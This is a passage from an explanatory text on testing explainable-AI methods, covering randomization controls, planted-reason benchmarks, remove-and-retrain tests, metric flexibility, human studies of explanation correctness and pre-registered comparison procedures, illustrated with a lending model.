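Claims about neurons and circuits need similar controls. If a researcher finds a group of neurons that seems to detect insults, running the same search on a network with random weights would show whether the search also finds meaningful-looking groups where the network has learned nothing. If it does, the group's apparent meaning is no evidence that the trained network learned to detect insults. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image maps, but say their approach applies to explanation methods in general.

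Another control keeps the trained network and changes randomly chosen parts of it, as in Yavuz's comparison of selected neurons with random ones. This can show that the selected neurons differ from others chosen at random, but not that they are the only ones involved. A search through thousands of possible circuits can also find some matches by luck. Repeating the search on untrained networks of the same size would show how many such matches to expect.

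### Planted reasons

Researchers can also test explanations by inventing data in which only certain features determine the label, training a model on it, and checking whether explanations name those features. The paper on *OpenXAI*, a collection of software and data for testing feature attributions, explains how this test can go wrong (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. The model may learn to use C and D instead and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then score poorly, because the test compares it with the features that determine the labels, not the features the model uses.

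Agarwal and colleagues therefore make all the features independent. Their program generates well-separated clusters of points, chooses at random which features matter in each cluster and how much, and computes the labels from a weighted sum. They prove that any accurate model trained on this data must rely on the features and weights the program chose. They also include a method that assigns importance at random, so that users can see whether an explanation method does better than guessing. The disadvantage is that the data leaves out correlated features, which are common in real data, as income and marriage may be in the bank's records, and which make it hardest to tell what a model uses.

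Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, tested explanations of models trained on a real task, sentiment analysis. In each model, one part selects some of the words in a text, and the other makes the prediction from those words alone.

Unselected words could still affect the prediction, because the first part of the model could use its selection as a code. For example, it might select "very" only when "good" follows, and the second part could learn to treat "very" as a sign of praise. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. To exclude it, they give the model only the selected words and keep the text only if the model selects all of them again. In the example, the model would receive "very" without "good" and select nothing, so they would discard the text.

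A word selected by the model counts as clearly relevant if removing it changes the prediction by more than a set amount. An explanation method makes an error if it ranks an unselected word first or above a clearly relevant one. LIME and SHAP usually made fewer errors than L2X, an explanation method designed to select words, but methods sometimes ranked a word with no influence first. A method that makes no errors could still be unfaithful, because the researchers don't know everything about how the model uses the selected words.

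An error by this standard may still be a true statement. Camburu and colleagues describe a program that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both "nice" and "very good", the program returns 0.9 without checking for "nice". The Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" ranks above "very" because "nice" would affect the score if other words were missing. They therefore warn against directly comparing methods that average over changed inputs with methods that select the features used for one input.

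### Testing explanations of the lending model

We can apply a planted-reason test to the lending model because we know its decision rule is "steady income or married". For the applicant with all three features, a good explanation should rank a deciding feature first, include marriage, and give no credit to long residence, which never changes a decision.

| Explanation | Deciding feature first | Includes marriage | No credit to residence |
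|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or occlusion, for the score | No | No | No |
| Shapley values for the score, past applicants as replacements | No | Yes | No |
| LIME for the score, kernel width 0.66 | No | Yes | No |
| LIME for the score, kernel width 1.67 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values for the score, with zeros | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anchor "steady income" | Yes | No | Yes |
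| Occlusion, for the decision | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley values for the decision, with zeros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All sufficient input subsets, with zeros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual that removes income and marriage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three explanations pass every test. The other seven are calculated correctly but fail. Five of them explain the score, and they fail because they credit residence. That is correct for the score, but an auditor looking for discrimination would care about the decision. The other two explain the decision, but the anchor fails because it leaves out marriage, and occlusion fails because it gives every feature a value of zero.

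The answer key also depends on what counts as using a feature. The two-tree version of the model checks income first and, because this applicant's income is steady, never checks marital status. Someone could therefore argue that "steady income" is the complete reason. An auditor should decide what counts as use before running the test, because afterwards it is easy to choose the definition that favours the better-looking explanation.

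A test also needs more than one planted rule. If the formula were 0.7 × b + 0.2 × c, where b is marriage and c is long residence, occlusion would give (0, 0.7, 0.2) and correctly put marriage first. Occlusion fails on the original formula because income and marriage are each enough alone. Agarwal and colleagues compute their labels from weighted sums, so their data may not expose this weakness. The program that always prints "steady income" meets two of the three requirements on the original model, but fails on the model that uses marriage instead.

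### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It doesn't require researchers to plant a known reason for the model's predictions. The researcher uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels (the top 10%, for example) with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and removed up to 90% of the pixels.

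Retraining the network on altered images keeps their unfamiliarity from distorting the test result. A network with 76.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 0.5% when researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. About 63 of the 76 points lost without retraining were due to the images being unfamiliar rather than to missing information.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" compared methods that rank pixels by importance with two rankings that don't depend on the model, a random one and one from an edge filter. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, although it takes more computation. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them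 and one that uses their variance.

A large fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels contained information about the label that the remaining ones couldn't replace. It doesn't show that the original network used those pixels, because the accuracy is measured on a new network. Suppose a bank records income from both the application form and the payroll, but its model uses only the form's figure. A faithful explanation would rank the form's figure first, but after its removal a new model could learn from the payroll figure and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove features in several stages, expecting accuracy to fall sharply when the last copy is removed.

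According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), Rong and colleagues found that ROAR ranked methods differently depending on whether it removed the most or the least important pixels first. They proposed ROAD, which avoids retraining.

An explanation can also get a better ROAR score without containing more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo blurred saliency maps before testing them (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023). Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. With one kind of blur, scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD.

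The likely reason is that blurred maps remove connected regions, which are harder than scattered pixels to reconstruct from the rest of the image. Song and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with two kinds of random removal, neither of which used any information about a model. A retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed half of each image as scattered pixels, but 28% accurate when they removed half as a single rectangle. ROAR results would be more convincing if researchers also compared each method with random regions of a similar shape.

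### Choosing the metric

A researcher who wants to avoid subjective ratings still has to choose which computational test to report. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on such metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. With so many available, a researcher who calculates every metric honestly can still select a favourable result. Suppose a new method and five rivals are equally good, so luck decides which comes first on any metric. With ten independent metrics, the new method has an 84% chance of coming first on at least one.

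One metric can be enough if its settings are flexible. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied a common faithfulness test that replaces the highest-ranked pixels in steps and records the network's output. A quick fall gives a low score, which is good. On handwritten digits, changing the replacement from random noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first:

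| Method | Score with noise | Score with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Both replacements are common in published research, so neither would look suspicious.

Wickstrøm and colleagues searched for settings that favoured a chosen method. They tried 18 combinations of three pixel-group sizes, three kinds of replacement, and scaled or unscaled attributions. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ordinary photographs, the saliency map kept winning, though sometimes by a very small margin. They recommend ranking the methods under every reasonable combination and averaging the ranks.

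This average makes it harder to hide a convenient choice, but a researcher still has to decide which combinations and rival methods to include. The average can also be hard to interpret. The saliency map scored best in all four comparisons reported for ordinary photographs but had the worst average rank. Across all four datasets, LRP and KernelSHAP had almost the same average rank (0.29 and 0.31, where 0 is best), and the ranks varied so much between settings that neither is clearly better. Publishing the separate results would let readers see these differences.

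### Testing usefulness with people

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone, so researchers also need to test what people can do with it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* did this by varying how correct the explanations were. A simulated AI sorted curves into two classes, depending on whether a short section contained a peak or a valley. Each curve contained other peaks and valleys of similar size, so the 200 participants needed a heat map to find the section that mattered. The researchers moved the heat map so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right section. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

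| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% correctness than at 85% or 100%, but lowering correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a small benefit to a loss of 15 percentage points. A small gain on a faithfulness metric may therefore not help users, though this experiment doesn't show where improvement stops mattering.

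Performance also varied widely between people, which averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, some participants predicted very well and others did barely better than guessing. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of predictions right. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so these ratings are least informative when the explanation is bad. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so researchers who want to measure understanding should ask participants to describe the pattern as well as make predictions.

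Unlike earlier studies, the experiment removed two common sources of bias, since participants had no prior beliefs about the curves and all the heat maps looked alike. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues found no clear relationship between correctness metrics and people's ability to predict a model's output in several image tasks. In some tasks, people made worse predictions with explanations that scored as more correct, perhaps because those explanations were also more complex. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map and found that which one was best depended on whether they were judged by self-reports, practical tasks or computational metrics. The new experiment gives clearer evidence about cause and effect, but it used a simple artificial rule and no real AI model, so the same levels of correctness may have different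 effects elsewhere.

### Procedures for a fair comparison

An analyst can reduce selective reporting by settling the explanation specification before seeing any explanation of the model under study. The specification should include the tie-breaking rule, the evaluation metric and its settings, and the result that would count as a failure. Depositing a dated copy of the specification with someone else makes later changes visible, although nobody can prove that the analyst didn't run the method earlier in private. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing the assumptions behind an attribution together with the heat map or ranking.

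A fixed specification can still be a bad one. For example, occlusion of the score hides the role of marriage for our applicant. It is better to try the candidate methods on planted models first, including some where either of two features is enough, and then fix the specification and run it on the real model. The analyst can then learn from mistakes without choosing the explanation that makes the real model look best.

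Analysts should report every method they ran, including those that gave awkward results. They can present the chosen method's explanation as the main result and note where another method's explanation conflicts with it on an important feature, such as marital status, so that readers know what to check.

When people compare explanations, researchers should hide the names of the methods and show the explanations in random order. This would have prevented participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues from choosing KernelSHAP because they already knew it. The explanations should also look alike, since anyone familiar with LIME may recognise its coloured patches. Hiding names doesn't prevent confirmation bias, because participants can still favour the reason they expected, such as "steady income" over "married".

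To detect that bias, researchers need to include flawed models and false explanations in their tests. Suppose a judge has to say whether each of 20 explanations is faithful, and accepts every one that cites "steady income" and rejects every one that cites "married". If all the models rely on income and half of the explanations are false, the judge gets all 20 right, because the expected explanation is always the true one. If half of the models rely on marriage instead, with five true and five false explanations for each kind of model, the judge accepts five true and five false explanations and rejects five of each. That gives only ten right answers, the number expected from guessing.

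Researchers can score such a test only if they know what the models' predictions actually depend on, so it works best with planted models. People may also be more suspicious in an experiment that warns them about false explanations than they are at work. The test measures whether people can tell true explanations from false ones when they try, which a satisfaction survey cannot measure.

### Using a readable model instead

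Cynthia Rudin proposes using models that people can read directly, which avoids many of these choices. If the bank publishes its formula, nobody has to choose a kernel width or a replacement value, and anyone can see that marriage affects the decision. For a lending decision with three yes-or-no features, this seems clearly better than any of the explanations in the table. A bank that can get equally good predictions from a readable model has little reason to use one that needs post-hoc explanation.

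It is less clear what to do for a photograph or a long text, because a formula over thousands of pixels is hardly readable and a readable model may be less accurate. The proposal also doesn't help a customer or regulator who has to question a model already in use.

People can also misread a readable model. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, some participants worked with a readable model, and participants across both tools missed more than half of the problems on average. A loan officer who sees that marriage raises the score may likewise assume there is a good reason for it.

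Some models also look easier to interpret than they are. The model that Camburu and colleagues used displays the words it selects and predicts from those words alone. But if it has learned a handshake, an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which other words the model selects. Camburu and colleagues had to test for this and discard the texts that failed before they could rely on the selected words to show what the model used.
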